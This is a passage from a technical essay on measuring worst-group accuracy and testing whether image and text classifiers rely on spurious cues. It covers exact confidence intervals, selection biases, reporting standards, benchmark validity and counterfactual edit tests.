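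Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when groups overlap, because their results then tend to be correlated. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use resampling to account for this. To certify groups as adequate, they compute lower bounds that hold for all groups at once. To flag groups that may have a problem, they only limit the expected share of false flags, for example to 10%, because a false alarm does less harm than a false certificate. A safety case requires the stricter standard, with bounds that hold for all groups at once. Their guarantees hold for large samples, so they help little with a group of 20 images.

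### When the model makes errors

A test that allows no errors rejects many good models. A model with a true accuracy of 98% gets 59 out of 59 right only 30% of the time, and it does so in four groups at once less than 1% of the time. Developers should therefore collect more examples and allow a few errors. The following combinations all establish 95% accuracy for one group at 95% confidence:

| Errors allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
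|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 | 208 |

With 208 examples per group and up to five errors allowed in each, the model with 98% accuracy passes in any one group about 76% of the time and in all four groups about a third of the time. This chance is worth calculating before collecting the data, because failing a good model is also a harmful mistake.

These numbers come from the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. If the model gets $k$ of $n$ examples right, the lower limit $p_L$ is the accuracy at which a result this good or better would have probability $\alpha$:

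$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i} = \alpha$$

With no errors this reduces to $p_L^{\,n} = \alpha$, the formula used above. For a two-sided interval, the evaluator uses $\alpha/2$ and finds the upper limit $p_U$ from the matching sum over $i = 0$ to $k$. A group with 90 correct answers out of 100 has an exact 95% interval from 82.4% to 95.1%. The lowest of the groups' one-sided lower limits is a valid lower limit for the true worst-group accuracy, again with no correction. It can exceed that accuracy only if the limit for the truly worst group does too.

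The textbook alternative takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. When a model makes no errors on a group, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% even if the group has only five examples. Bootstrapping, which resamples the test data, has the same defect because every resample of five correct answers is also all correct. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) reports that bootstrap intervals for small groups are often off-centre and too narrow.

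Two recent works on subgroup performance, the software toolbox *meval* (2025) and *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), use Wilson's interval for accuracy instead. It is much more reliable than the textbook interval in small groups, but its lower limit can be slightly too high when accuracy is near 100%. With a one-sided Wilson limit, a developer could claim accuracy above 95% after 52 correct answers out of 52, but a model with exactly 95% accuracy has a 6.9% chance of that result. The exact interval keeps the chance of such a false claim at or below the stated 5%, so it is the better choice when a safety claim depends on a threshold.

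The clinical study also tests whether each subgroup differs significantly from all the other patients. This is a sensible way to look for problems, but a nonsignificant difference does not show that a group is safe. Suppose the model is right for 17 of 20 patients in one group and for 950 of 1,000 others. After a Bonferroni correction for four groups, the ten-point gap is not significant. The exact interval for accuracy in the small group runs from 62% to 97%, so the data are consistent with a serious failure.

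### Why the lowest score tends to be too low

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 90% in each of four groups, and the test set holds 100 examples of each. Each measured accuracy varies around 90% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The evaluator reports the lowest of the four, whose expected value is 1.03 standard deviations below 90%, or about 87%. With 1,728 groups of 100, the expected lowest accuracy would be about 79%, even though the model is equally good in every group.

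Mussard and colleagues give a formula for this effect that puts the expected minimum of $m$ groups $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations below the mean. The formula is an approximation for large $m$, and for four groups it gives 1.67 standard deviations instead of 1.03, which would put the expected minimum at 85%.

This bias is at least on the safe side for a developer who has to exceed a threshold, but it distorts comparisons. A model tested on 64 groups will tend to look worse than an equally good one tested on four, and when the groups are small, noise can look like a weakness in the model. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed the same effect for the gap between the best and worst groups. They divided 5,000 simulated people into between five and 150 equal groups, and the smaller the groups were, the more the measured gap exceeded the true one. Such exaggerated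 gaps can lead developers to retrain a model that had no problem, making it less accurate for everyone.

Bootstrapping the minimum does not fix this. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) took the worst subpopulation's score in each of 1,000 resamples of the test data and built its interval from those scores. But each resample adds noise to already noisy estimates. By Lum and colleagues' variance formula, the resampled minimum in the four-group example would average about 85.6%, further from the true 90% than the original 87%. An exact interval for each group avoids the problem because the evaluator does not have to estimate the distribution of the minimum.

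### Why a tuned score tends to be too high

Developers usually train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the one that does best on a validation set, which is separate from the training and test data. If the validation set contains only a few examples of the rare group, the version they keep may have done best by chance.

If a minority group has two examples, a model that guesses at random has a 25% chance of getting both right. If the developer tries 20 such models and their guesses are independent, the chance that at least one scores 100% on the group is $1 - 0.75^{20}$, or 99.7%. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) had two validation examples per minority group in most of their experiments and called the resulting model selection "inherently unreliable".

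Benchmarks can hide how noisy accuracy is when measured on a small group. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set as well as the test set, and they warned that tuning would be noisier in practice. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 1,199 images in that validation set. An ordinary random split of that size would have included about 14 waterbirds on land. A model with a true accuracy of 85% in that group has a 10% chance of getting all 14 right, so a developer who tried a few dozen equally good settings would probably see at least one perfect score.

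Measuring worst-group accuracy on a test set that played no part in choosing the model, the decision threshold or the groups removes the upward bias in the reported number, but it does not improve the choice of model. To improve that choice, Mussard and colleagues suggest selecting models by the average of the three lowest group accuracies, which is less sensitive to luck in any one group. With 64 groups, this gave a higher final worst-group accuracy than selecting by the single lowest group accuracy on five of six datasets, although some of the gains were within the margin of error. With 16 groups, it helped on only three.

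Taking the minimum over groups can bias a validation score downward, and tuning on the same score can bias it upward. The sizes of these two biases depend on different things, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

### What to report with the score

A reader can judge a worst-group score only if the developer reports the counts behind it. The tuned group DRO model's worst-group score of 88.9% on CelebA is about 160 correct answers out of 180. The exact 95% interval runs from about 83% to 93%, and the one-sided lower limit is about 84%. A developer could therefore claim in a safety case that accuracy for this group is at least about 84%, but not that it is 88.9%.

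The report should give such figures for every group, along with:

- How the developer defined the groups, and whether this happened before anyone saw the test results.
- Any groups that the evaluator merged or left out. Tools such as *meval* let the user set a minimum group size, and a group below it disappears from the minimum without having passed anything.
- The type of interval, the confidence level, and whether the limits hold for each group separately or for all of them together.
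- How many versions of the model the developer compared, on what data, and how many examples of the smallest group those data contained.
- Whether some test examples come from the same patient, video or place. If they do, the intervals above are too narrow.
- Whether the score belongs to the exact model that will go into use. The interval covers only the luck of drawing the test set, so a retrained model needs a new test, even with the same settings.
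- The average accuracy, with the weights used to compute it.

Worst-group accuracy also doesn't account for how common each class is in use. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets and found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision. A class's precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest value across classes. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease and the model is right for 90% of the patients in every group. Among 10,000 patients, it would correctly identify 90 of the 100 who are sick and raise false alarms for 990 who are healthy, so about one alarm in twelve would be correct. A clinic deciding whether to act on the alarms needs to know this precision as well as the worst-group accuracy.

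## What a worst-group score says about reliance

Papers often use a good worst-group score as evidence of what a model relies on. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025), for example, treats high worst-group accuracy and a small gap between average and worst-group accuracy as signs that a classifier is robust to spurious correlations. But a model could meet this standard while relying on a spurious feature, or miss it without relying on one, even if the test set were large enough to remove all statistical error.

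### Two models that the score ranks the wrong way

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on bird photographs. A quarter of the birds are waterbirds, the rest are landbirds, and each kind appears equally often on water and on land.

In 10% of the photographs in every group, reeds or branches hide the bird. The guessing model follows the background in these photographs, answering "waterbird" if it shows water and "landbird" if it shows land. In the other 90% it ignores the background and is right 99% of the time. Its guesses are always right when the background matches the bird and always wrong when it does not:

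$$\text{matching groups: } 0.9 \times 99\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 99.1\%$$
$$\text{mismatched groups: } 0.9 \times 99\% + 0.1 \times 0\% = 89.1\%$$

The bird-only model never uses the background. It correctly classifies 95% of landbirds and 80% of waterbirds, whatever the background, perhaps because its training data had fewer waterbirds.

| | Guessing model | Bird-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 99.1% | 80% |
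| Waterbirds on land | 89.1% | 80% |
| Landbirds on land | 99.1% | 95% |
| Landbirds on water | 89.1% | 95% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 89.1% | 80% |
| Average minus worst group | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |
| Flip rate | 10% | 0% |

An evaluator who went by worst-group accuracy, or by the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, would choose the guessing model, even though it misclassifies every hidden bird on a mismatched background. At a misty wetland where 60% of the birds are hidden, its accuracy in the mismatched groups would fall to 0.4 × 99%, or about 40%. The bird-only model probably needs more waterbirds in its training data, and changing the backgrounds there would not fix its problem.

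### Comparing cue values within one class

A better diagnostic for reliance is the accuracy gap between cue values within one class. For class $y$,

$$\Delta_y = \text{Acc}_{y,\text{match}} - \text{Acc}_{y,\text{mismatch}}$$

where "match" means the background that usually accompanies the class in the training data. The gap is 10 points in both classes for the guessing model and zero for the bird-only model. Comparing birds of the same class removes the effect of one class being harder than the other.

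If the birds of a class are equally difficult on both backgrounds, the two accuracies also put limits on the flip rate. When a change of background turns a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, the prediction must have changed, so the flip rate $F_y$ is at least as large as the gap. Whenever the prediction changes, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, so the flip rate cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates:

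$$|\Delta_y| \leq F_y \leq (1-\text{Acc}_{y,\text{match}}) + (1-\text{Acc}_{y,\text{mismatch}})$$

In the earlier example of a model that gets 98% of waterbirds right on water and 85% on land, this means the flip rate, already known to be at least 13%, is at most 17%. More generally, a worst-group accuracy of $\tau$ limits the flip rate to at most $2(1-\tau)$. A score of 99% is good evidence that the model rarely relies on the background for images like those in the test, since at most 2% of predictions could change. With a score of 90%, up to 20% of predictions could change.

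A gap of zero does not prove invariance, because changes in opposite directions can cancel. If 5% of waterbirds are recognised only on water and another 5% only on land, the gap is zero but the flip rate is 10%. With two classes, zero gaps in both mean that the prediction is statistically independent of the background given the label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) treats this independence as necessary for invariance under certain causal assumptions, but not sufficient. It calls the difference a fundamental restriction of observational data, but reports that training models to satisfy the independence condition worked well in practice. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show that conditional independence alone implies nothing about how close a model is to invariance.

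Unequal difficulty causes a separate problem. In ordinary photographs, the waterbirds on land may differ from those on water in distance, posture or species. Let $A$ be the model's accuracy on waterbirds photographed on water, $B$ its accuracy on the same birds if someone moved them to land, and $C$ its accuracy on the waterbirds actually photographed on land. Then

$$\Delta = (A - B) + (B - C)$$

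The first bracket is the effect of the background, and the second is the difference in difficulty. Either can hide or imitate the other:

- Suppose photographers stand further from waterbirds on land, and the bird-only model's accuracy there drops to 70%. Then $A = B = 80\%$ and $C = 70\%$. The gap is 10 points, as large as the guessing model's, although the model still ignores the background.
- Suppose instead that photographers get so close to waterbirds on land that none of them is hidden. The guessing model then scores 99.1% on water and 99.0% on land. The gap almost disappears, but moving the birds from water to land would still cost the model 10 points.

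An evaluator can reduce this problem by comparing photographs in which the birds are similarly large and visible. Measuring $B$ itself requires edited images.

Pasting birds onto backgrounds, as in Waterbirds, should make the groups more equal in difficulty, but a gap can still be hard to interpret. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) covered everything outside the regions its model had selected as foreground in 1,000 Waterbirds images. The gap fell from 27.1 to 10.6 points for landbirds and from 21.2 to 5.2 for waterbirds. The remaining gaps could come from background left inside the selected regions or from birds that were harder to isolate on some backgrounds.

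### Raising the score without reducing reliance

Worst-group accuracy is in effect a form of recall, the share of a class's examples that the model identifies correctly. It tends to rise with adjusted accuracy, which gives every group equal weight, but Yang and colleagues found that precision and many other metrics tend to fall as it rises. A developer can trade precision for worst-group accuracy by moving the decision threshold, without changing how the model uses the spurious cue, so a higher score may not mean that the model relies on the cue less.

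Suppose a model adds up evidence that a bird is a waterbird. The bird itself contributes a normally distributed amount, with a mean of +1.5 for waterbirds and −1.5 for landbirds and a standard deviation of 1. A water background adds 0.5 and a land background subtracts 0.5. The model answers "waterbird" if the total exceeds a threshold. Standard training would tend to set this threshold above zero because waterbirds are rare.

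| | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 65.5% | 84.1% |
| Landbirds on water | 94.5% | 84.1% |
| Landbirds on land | 99.5% | 97.7% |
| Precision for "waterbird" | 90% | 77% |
| Flip rate | 10.4% | 13.6% |

Lowering the threshold raises worst-group accuracy by almost 19 points without changing the background's weight. The flip rate increases because more landbirds are now close to the threshold.

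Retraining only a network's last layer can also raise worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained the feature-extracting layers and the final classifier separately. On datasets dominated by spurious correlations, balancing the data for the classifier substantially improved worst-group accuracy, while balancing them for the earlier layers made almost no difference. A network could therefore score well while still extracting information about the background, so a high score provides little evidence about the mechanism claim.

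Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured how much reliance remains after such retraining. Each of their test images joins a photograph to a handwritten digit. The photograph determines the label, and the digit is a spurious cue. They replaced each part in turn with the corresponding part of another image and measured how much the model's output changed. If $E_\text{photo}$ and $E_\text{digit}$ are the sizes of these changes, the photograph's share of the effect is the average of

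$$\frac{E_\text{photo}}{E_\text{photo} + E_\text{digit}}$$

They compared standard training with deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on a small balanced dataset, and with their own method, which also learns which parts of the image to emphasise.

| Training | Accuracy when the digit misleads | Photograph's share of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.5% | 69.9% |
| DFR | 75.6% | 81.6% |
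| Deep attention reweighting | 79.0% | 95.2% |

The photograph's share was 95.6% for a model trained on data in which the digit did not predict the label, so the last method's share is close to what we would expect from a model that does not rely on the digit. Accuracy ranks the three methods correctly but understates the difference between the last two, which are 3.4 points apart in accuracy and 13.6 points apart in the photograph's share.

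Worst-group accuracy can also rank models wrongly by how much they rely on spurious features. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) compares two models of face photographs, one that used a single spurious feature, earrings, and one that used two, earrings and hair colour. The earrings-only model was least accurate for people who wore lipstick but no earrings, and the model that also used hair colour was more accurate for that group.

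### Whether the benchmarks measure spurious correlation

Developers often choose a training method because it has a high worst-group score on public benchmarks. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that which method they would choose depends heavily on the benchmark. In published results from Yang and colleagues' project, scores on Waterbirds correlated negatively with scores on NICO++, a dataset of 60 kinds of object in varying contexts. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

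Bell and colleagues proposed three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- **ERM failure:** standard training (ERM) produces unequal accuracy across groups.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods get different worst-group scores.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agrees less with dissimilar ones.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they estimated how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They trained one model normally and another with more weight on examples from small groups, and compared the probabilities that the two gave to the correct labels in the worst test group:

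$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{standard}})}$$

This log Bayes factor, $K$, is positive when reweighting helps. It was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. As a check, Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA, and $K$ rose. When they instead put the birds from Waterbirds on urban and rural backgrounds, $K$ was again 1.32.

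ImageNetBG, a test of image backgrounds, failed all three criteria. A standard model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.65 points across its groups, so the dataset had no real worst group. MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, met the first two criteria but lacked convergent validity. The same was true of a dataset of animals and plants that Bell and colleagues deliberately built without a usable spurious cue.

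The NICO++ results resemble those of the bird-only model on a larger scale. The best method reached a worst-group accuracy of only 37.8%, but the negative $K$ suggests that spurious correlation is not the main reason. Yang and colleagues list some groups with no training images. A low worst-group score on NICO++ is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on context.

The rankings on NICO++ are also unstable. In Yang and colleagues' results for developers without group labels, DFR came first on both Waterbirds and NICO++. Several other methods scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% on NICO++ with no variation between runs, which suggests that the worst group contains very few test images. The finding that benchmarks measure different things is better supported than the rank of any one method.

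Bell and colleagues recommend that developers calculate $K$ for their own data and use the best method from the benchmark with the closest value. This approach did as well as or better than the alternatives on five of eight datasets. But it never gained more than about two points over choosing the method that performs best on average across valid benchmarks, and on one dataset it lost almost eight. Calculating $K$ also requires group labels. Because the reweighting corrects for rare classes too, $K$ could be positive for a dataset in which waterbirds are merely rare.

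### Benchmark scores in 2026

In October 2026, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, compared a dozen methods on four common benchmarks. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used CMNIST, which consists of coloured handwritten digits with colour as the spurious cue, and CivilComments, in which a model has to recognise toxic comments and mentions of identity groups are the cue. These are worst-group accuracies:

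| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CMNIST | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.6% | 47.7% | 3.4% | 58.6% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% | 69.0% |
| Best in the comparison | 90.9% | 91.0% | 73.3% | 72.9% |

Group DRO (2019) is within two points of the best method on three of the four datasets. CMNIST leaves little to gain, because 25% of its labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only the digit's shape can expect no more than about 75%. Higher scores are possible on Waterbirds, where Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained on images with swapped backgrounds and exceeded DFR's 90.7% by more than two points.

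Some of the remaining errors on Waterbirds have nothing to do with backgrounds. The dataset mislabels three species of landbird as waterbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) corrected these labels, and group DRO then scored 94.1%. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained and tested a network on images with the background removed, and it reached only 85.6% in its worst group. Several methods score higher on the full images, which Liu and colleagues consider a possible sign of overfitting to the benchmark. But their network used standard training, which gives less weight to the rarer class, so a model that ignores backgrounds might score higher than 85.6% without overfitting.

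### What a score near 90% implies for a new system

Near-90% results show that these methods can greatly reduce a known weakness when the data meet certain conditions. Several experiments changed one condition at a time:

| Change | Method | Usual score | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mismatched backgrounds in training (Waterbirds) | DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| No mismatched backgrounds in training (Waterbirds) | Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
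| Blond men wear glasses only in the test (CelebA) | Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| 30% of training labels wrong (Waterbirds) | Group DRO | 90.6% | 52.2% |

Roder and Schweighofer made the first change. Both methods need at least some examples that break the correlation, and a hospital that has always tagged its sick patients' films may have none. The size of the drop varies with the setup. In Liu and colleagues' version, DFR fell from 89.7% to 48.2%. Background swapping does not need examples that break the correlation, and it still scored 92.2% without them.

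The change to CelebA comes from Jo, Kim and Chae, and the one involving wrong labels from the 2026 comparison. In the CelebA experiment, Group DRO kept the same group definitions, but the blond men in the test no longer looked like those in training. A developer whose rare group has only a few dozen examples can expect some difference of this kind between training and test examples.

The high scores also depend on networks pretrained on large collections of photographs. When Chew and Wang trained a smaller network on Waterbirds from scratch, the best method reached only 76.7% on birds with mismatched backgrounds. Developers working with unusual sensors or rare medical images may not have a suitable pretrained network.

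Using a large general model without further training does not avoid the problem either. Roder and Schweighofer found that CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text, had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% on Waterbirds but between 79.6% and 92.4% on six tests with dog breeds. Qwen3-VL, a 2025 vision-language model, reached 70.6% on Waterbirds when instructed to ignore the background. CLIP's average accuracy on Waterbirds was only 60%, so part of its low worst-group score may be due to trouble with the category "waterbird" itself.

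A developer can reasonably cite a benchmark score as the reason to try a method, after checking that the new training data contain enough reliably labelled examples that break the correlation. The developer still has to report the new model's group accuracies and within-class gaps, along with any known differences in difficulty between the groups.

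## Testing the model by changing the cue and nothing else

The most direct test of reliance is to give the model two inputs that differ only in the suspect cue and compare its outputs. Both inputs show the same bird, patient or text, so differences in difficulty between groups cannot distort the result as they can with group accuracies. The evaluator doesn't need to know the correct label, only that changing the cue does not change it. It is hard, however, to make sure that nothing else in the input has changed.

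### The flip rate and the spurious score

The flip rate, the share of pairs in which the predicted class changes, counts changes in every direction. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, defined a narrower measure for a cue that points to one class. They take inputs that lack the cue and that the model does not already assign to that class. The spurious score is the share of these that move into the class when the cue is added:

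$$S = P\big(f(x^{+c}) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $j$ is the class that the cue $c$ accompanies in training, and $x^{+c}$ is the input with the cue added.

Suppose a model predicts pneumonia for 200 of 1,000 X-rays that have no hospital tag. The evaluator adds the tag to all 1,000. The model now predicts pneumonia for 320 of the other 800 as well, and its predictions for the first 200 stay the same. The spurious score is 320/800, or 0.40, and the flip rate is 320/1,000, or 32%.

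To test explanation methods, Adebayo and colleagues needed models whose reliance on spurious cues was known. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, after adding a tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. They called a model "spurious" if its score for any of these cues was above 0.85, and "normal" if its scores for all three cues were below 0.1 in every class.

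These cut-offs identify clear cases for an experiment, but scores between them are still evidence of reliance. At 0.40, the tag changes the diagnosis for two in five eligible patients, presumably those whose other evidence is weakest. Even a score below 0.1 does not establish invariance, since at 0.08 the tag would still add 64 pneumonia diagnoses among the 800 patients. A safety case should have its own limit, based on the harm a flip can do.

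### Making valid pairs

An evaluator can add the cue, remove it, or swap one value for another. Adding is often easiest, because a tag can be copied from a real film, while removing one means making up the part of the image it covered. Both are worth testing, since a model may respond to them differently.

A flipped prediction counts against the model only if the edit leaves the correct label unchanged. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) uses the term "flip rate" for pairs in which a small edit turns harmful content into harmless content. A good model should flip on every such pair, so anyone comparing published flip rates has to check whether the edits change the correct label.

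The edit also has to change the whole cue. In one task in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the cue is a single sentence stating an opinion, so replacing or deleting that sentence changes all of the cue and nothing else. In another, the cue is a person's gender, and a language model has to change the pronouns, gendered nouns, honorifics and first names, including names inside email addresses. If it misses one, part of the cue remains and the flip rate may be too low.

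### Control edits

Editing leaves traces such as blurred edges or odd textures, and a model may react to these instead of the cue. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) removed objects as rectangles because a hole with the object's outline would still reveal what had been there.

To check whether the editing itself changes predictions, the evaluator can make a control edit, which uses the same tool on an area of the same size and shape but leaves the cue alone. If erasing a tag flips 12% of predictions and erasing a similar patch elsewhere flips 9%, most of the flips from the first edit probably have nothing to do with the tag.

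*Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) used several such controls to test whether models depend on a feature they should use, the lesion in a medical image, rather than a spurious one. Gurram erased the lesions and, as a control, made matching edits elsewhere in the same images. A second control altered a ring just outside the lesion, in case models reacted to any edit at that site. Gurram also repeated the test with other editing tools and filtered the images until a texture classifier could barely tell lesion edits from control edits (AUC 0.56).

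Many of the erasures may have been incomplete. Two trainee physicians could hardly tell edited images from unedited ones, but they still reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. Nine frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, reported between 41.1% and 61.6% of the erased lesions, and some of those answers may have been reasonable. The evidence is stronger for colonoscopy, where the physicians' readings suggested that the polyps were gone but the models still reported 45% of them. Evaluators who remove a cue should therefore ask people both whether they can still see it and whether the image looks edited.

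### When no predictions flip

If none of $n$ independent pairs flips, the flip rate may still be above zero. The calculation that gave 59 error-free examples for 95% accuracy also gives an upper limit on the flip rate, at 95% confidence:

$$F_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The limit is 1% with 300 pairs and 0.1% with 3,000. No finite test can prove that changing the cue never changes the prediction. The limit applies only to the kinds of input and edit tested.

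Several edits of one photograph are not independent pairs. If an evaluator puts each of 300 birds on ten backgrounds and sees no flips, the safe choice is $n = 300$. This gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of birds for which at least one of the ten edits causes a flip.

### Background swaps in photographs

*Noise or Signal* (2020) tested image classifiers by cutting out objects and placing them on new backgrounds. One test set used backgrounds from other images of the same class, and another used backgrounds from random classes. Both sets contain traces of cutting and pasting, so the first is a control for the second. Accuracy was 6.0 to 22.0 points lower on random backgrounds. One classifier scored 91.0% with matching backgrounds and 78.0% with random ones. Because both scores are for the same objects, its flip rate must be between 13% and 31%.

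Changing the background can also shift a model's probabilities without changing the class it predicts. Chang and colleagues gave each object a background from a specific other class and measured how much the probability of that class rose. It rose by an average of 10.1 percentage points for a standard network. They also compared two networks trained on different kinds of edited images. The one with the higher accuracy on these misleading backgrounds, 53.3% against 50.0%, also had the larger rise, 9.2 points against 7.4. It apparently recognised the objects better but relied more on the background.

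Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, applied a similar test to three models that match images with text. They made 23,176 composites, four for each bird, keeping the bird's position and size fixed. They measured how much the margin, the difference between the two classes' scores, changed when the background switched between land and water. As a control, they replaced the background with another of the same type.

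| Model | Change from a different type, relative to the control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 1.67 | 1.63 to 1.72 |
| LAION CLIP | 1.56 | 1.52 to 1.60 |
| SigLIP | 1.39 | 1.35 to 1.43 |

All three models responded more to a change of type, but the control edits produced 60% to 72% as much movement. Without the control, an evaluator would have attributed all of the movement to the difference between land and water. Even a ratio of 1 would not show that a model ignores backgrounds, because the control swaps also change the scenery. A model that relied on bamboo, for example, might react strongly to both kinds of swap.

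The new background sometimes hides part of the object. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) placed each of 44 seals in 15 environments, and a seal detector missed the seal in 42 of the 660 composites (6.4%). Of those misses, 29 were in the beach, rocky and winter scenes, where sand, rocks or snow sometimes covered parts of the animal. An evaluator should inspect every flipped pair before counting it as reliance, and also a sample of the unflipped pairs. Checking only the flips would bias the rate downward.

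### Minimal edits to text

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on deciding whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Negation is a well-known spurious cue in this task because second sentences with words such as "never" are more often contradictions in the training data.

For each of ten cues, they took these steps:

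1. Write the cue as a short program that returns true or false for any example.
2. Have GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove the cue while keeping the relationship between the sentences.
3. Run the program again to confirm that the cue is gone, and have a different language model check that the relationship still holds. Rewrite any example that fails.
4. Measure how much the tested model's probability for the associated label falls. Count the cue as used if the average fall exceeds three percentage points and is statistically significant.

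BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the cue that pairs "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although that cue raised the odds of its label tenfold in the data. An audit of the dataset alone would have ranked this cue near the top.

In a check of 100 accepted edits, the original label was still correct for 94, so the true error rate could plausibly be between 2% and 13%. A perfect model should change its answer when an edit changes the correct label, so a 6% error rate could lower the average probability by up to six points, twice the threshold. Effects only slightly above the threshold are therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava also removed co-occurring cues together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each cue contributes.

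### Counterfactual invariance and its traces in ordinary data

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* gives the ideal behind these tests a formal definition. Let $X(z)$ be the input that would have arisen if the cue had taken the value $z$ and everything that does not depend on the cue had stayed the same. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to the cue if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

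for all values $z$ and $z'$, with probability one. This is more demanding than passing a test with pasted backgrounds. A real bird on water would have different light on its feathers, and $X(z)$ includes that difference.

The definition concerns inputs that nobody observes, but it implies patterns in ordinary data. The expected pattern depends on how the data arose. In the table, $Z$ is the cue, $Y$ is the label, and $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of".

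| How the data arose | Pattern that an invariant model must show |
|---|---|
| The label causes the input, as a disease causes signs on an X-ray | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| The input causes the label, and a common cause links label and cue | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| The input causes the label, and selection of the examples links label and cue | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, if the parts of the input that the cue affects do not influence the label |

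The within-class accuracy gap is based on the first pattern. Applying the second pattern to Waterbirds would reject a perfect model. In the training set, such a model would answer "waterbird" for 85% of the images with water and 2% of those with land, because those are the actual proportions of waterbirds on each background.

An evaluator can make the opposite mistake when the input causes the label. Suppose a model predicts whether readers will find a review helpful, and the suspect cue is the review's sentiment. Readers vote a review helpful if it is well written or covers a popular product. Popular products get only positive reviews, other products get only negative ones, and half the reviews of each kind are well written. A model that uses only writing quality predicts "helpful" for half the positive reviews and half the negative ones, as the second pattern requires. Among the reviews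 that readers voted helpful, it predicts "helpful" for all the negative ones but only half the positive ones. An evaluator who compared predictions within each class would wrongly conclude that the model relies on sentiment.

If the evaluator has enough data and has assumed the right causal structure, a clear violation of the pattern shows that the model is not invariant. A model can pass without being invariant, because opposite changes can cancel, as they can in the accuracy gap. The checks are therefore useful for rejecting models. They are also useful when nobody can edit the cue.

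### Cues that are hard to edit

The direction of the X-ray beam affects the whole image, unlike a tag in one corner. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator, RadCF, that can change this direction. They then trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, each on data with a stronger spurious correlation between fluid and beam direction than the last. When RadCF changed the direction, the share of predictions that flipped rose from 11% for the classifier trained without the correlation to 47% for the one trained with the strongest. AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 and did not reveal the problem.

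The 11% is a reminder that a generator may change more than the cue. Xing and colleagues check their edits in three ways:

- **Composition:** an edit that sets the cue to its existing value should return the same image.
- **Reversibility:** changing the cue and then changing it back should restore the original.
- **Effectiveness:** separate classifiers should recognise the new cue value and find the other attributes unchanged.

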